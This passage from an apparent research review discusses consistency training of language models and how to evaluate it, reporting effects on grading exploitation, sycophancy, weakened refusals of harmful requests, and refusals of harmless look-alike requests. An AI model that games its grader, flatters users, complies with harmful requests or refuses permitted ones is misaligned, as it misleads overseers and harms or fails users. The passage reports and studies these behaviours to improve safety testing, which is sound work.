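Some of the improvements may have little to do with consistency. When Africa and Mani simply trained each model on its own most likely answers, exploitation of the grading also fell in 70% of runs, and sycophancy didn't increase. They also considered whether choosing the best of k answers makes a model worse by favoring misaligned answers, an effect that would grow with k. Misalignment varied by less than 10 points between low- and high-scoring answers in most cases, so selection can't account for most of the changes.

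Refusals also weakened after consistency training. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The faults in this study are artificial, but the result is a good reason to repeat safety tests after consistency training.

### Ignoring a cue that is right

Even with a well-behaved model, consistency training helps only if the added text should make no difference. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for choosing the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it.

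All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they reduced how often the models followed right ones by about as much. On questions that a model got wrong on its own, it followed both right and wrong suggestions more than half the time before training, and training reduced both rates by similar amounts. This happened because a model can minimise the loss by ignoring every suggestion. Also, 80% of the suggestions in the training data were wrong.

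The researchers then changed BCT's targets to account for whether the suggestion was right, but this mostly weakened the whole effect. They point to a more promising method from other work. In that method, the suggestion is right half the time and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers. Models trained this way still did well when the suggestion was right.

The position of the suggestion also mattered. Training always put it before the question. On suggestions that the original Llama followed about equally often before and after the answer options, ACT reduced how often the model followed wrong ones by 82% when they came before the options and by 17% when they came after. BCT made Llama more likely to follow a wrong suggestion at the very end of the prompt. Varying the suggestion's position during training made BCT work at the end too, but on Llama this halved the benefit at the beginning.

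The training also left the underlying mechanism in place. Gupta and colleagues reset a few attention heads to the activity they would have had without the suggestion, which corrected 60% to 91% of the models' remaining errors. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The models are small and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

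### What an evaluation has to hold out

A "held-out" test can use new questions in a familiar wording or new kinds of wording, and Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to state which they used. Only a test with new kinds of wording can support a claim that a model has learned a behaviour in general.

Suppose a developer trains a model not to endorse wrong answers, using prompts that begin "I think the answer is B". The training data should then leave out, and the test should include:

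- the same suggestion in other words and at other places in the prompt;
- other sources of pressure, such as an earlier wrong answer in the conversation;
- right suggestions on the same questions, which the model should still accept;
- unrelated safety problems, such as jailbreaks, that the training might make worse.

For refusals, the counterpart of a correct suggestion is a harmless request that closely resembles a harmful one. The test needs such requests with varying degrees of similarity to the training data, because a model may handle the less similar ones well and still refuse the more similar ones.

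If the developer also claims that the model recognises flattery, the test has to include judging other models' replies for flattery and describing its own tendencies, with no examples of either task in the training data.

The test also needs a control model trained on its own answers to plain prompts. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, such a control produced two thirds of BCT's reduction on Gemma, even though its training data contained no suggestions.

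An average over wordings can hide failures. If a model refuses each of 20 wordings of a harmful request 95% of the time, and the outcomes are independent, it refuses all 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Failures probably cluster on certain requests, which would raise that figure by an amount the average doesn't show, so an evaluation should report how many requests the model refused in every wording.
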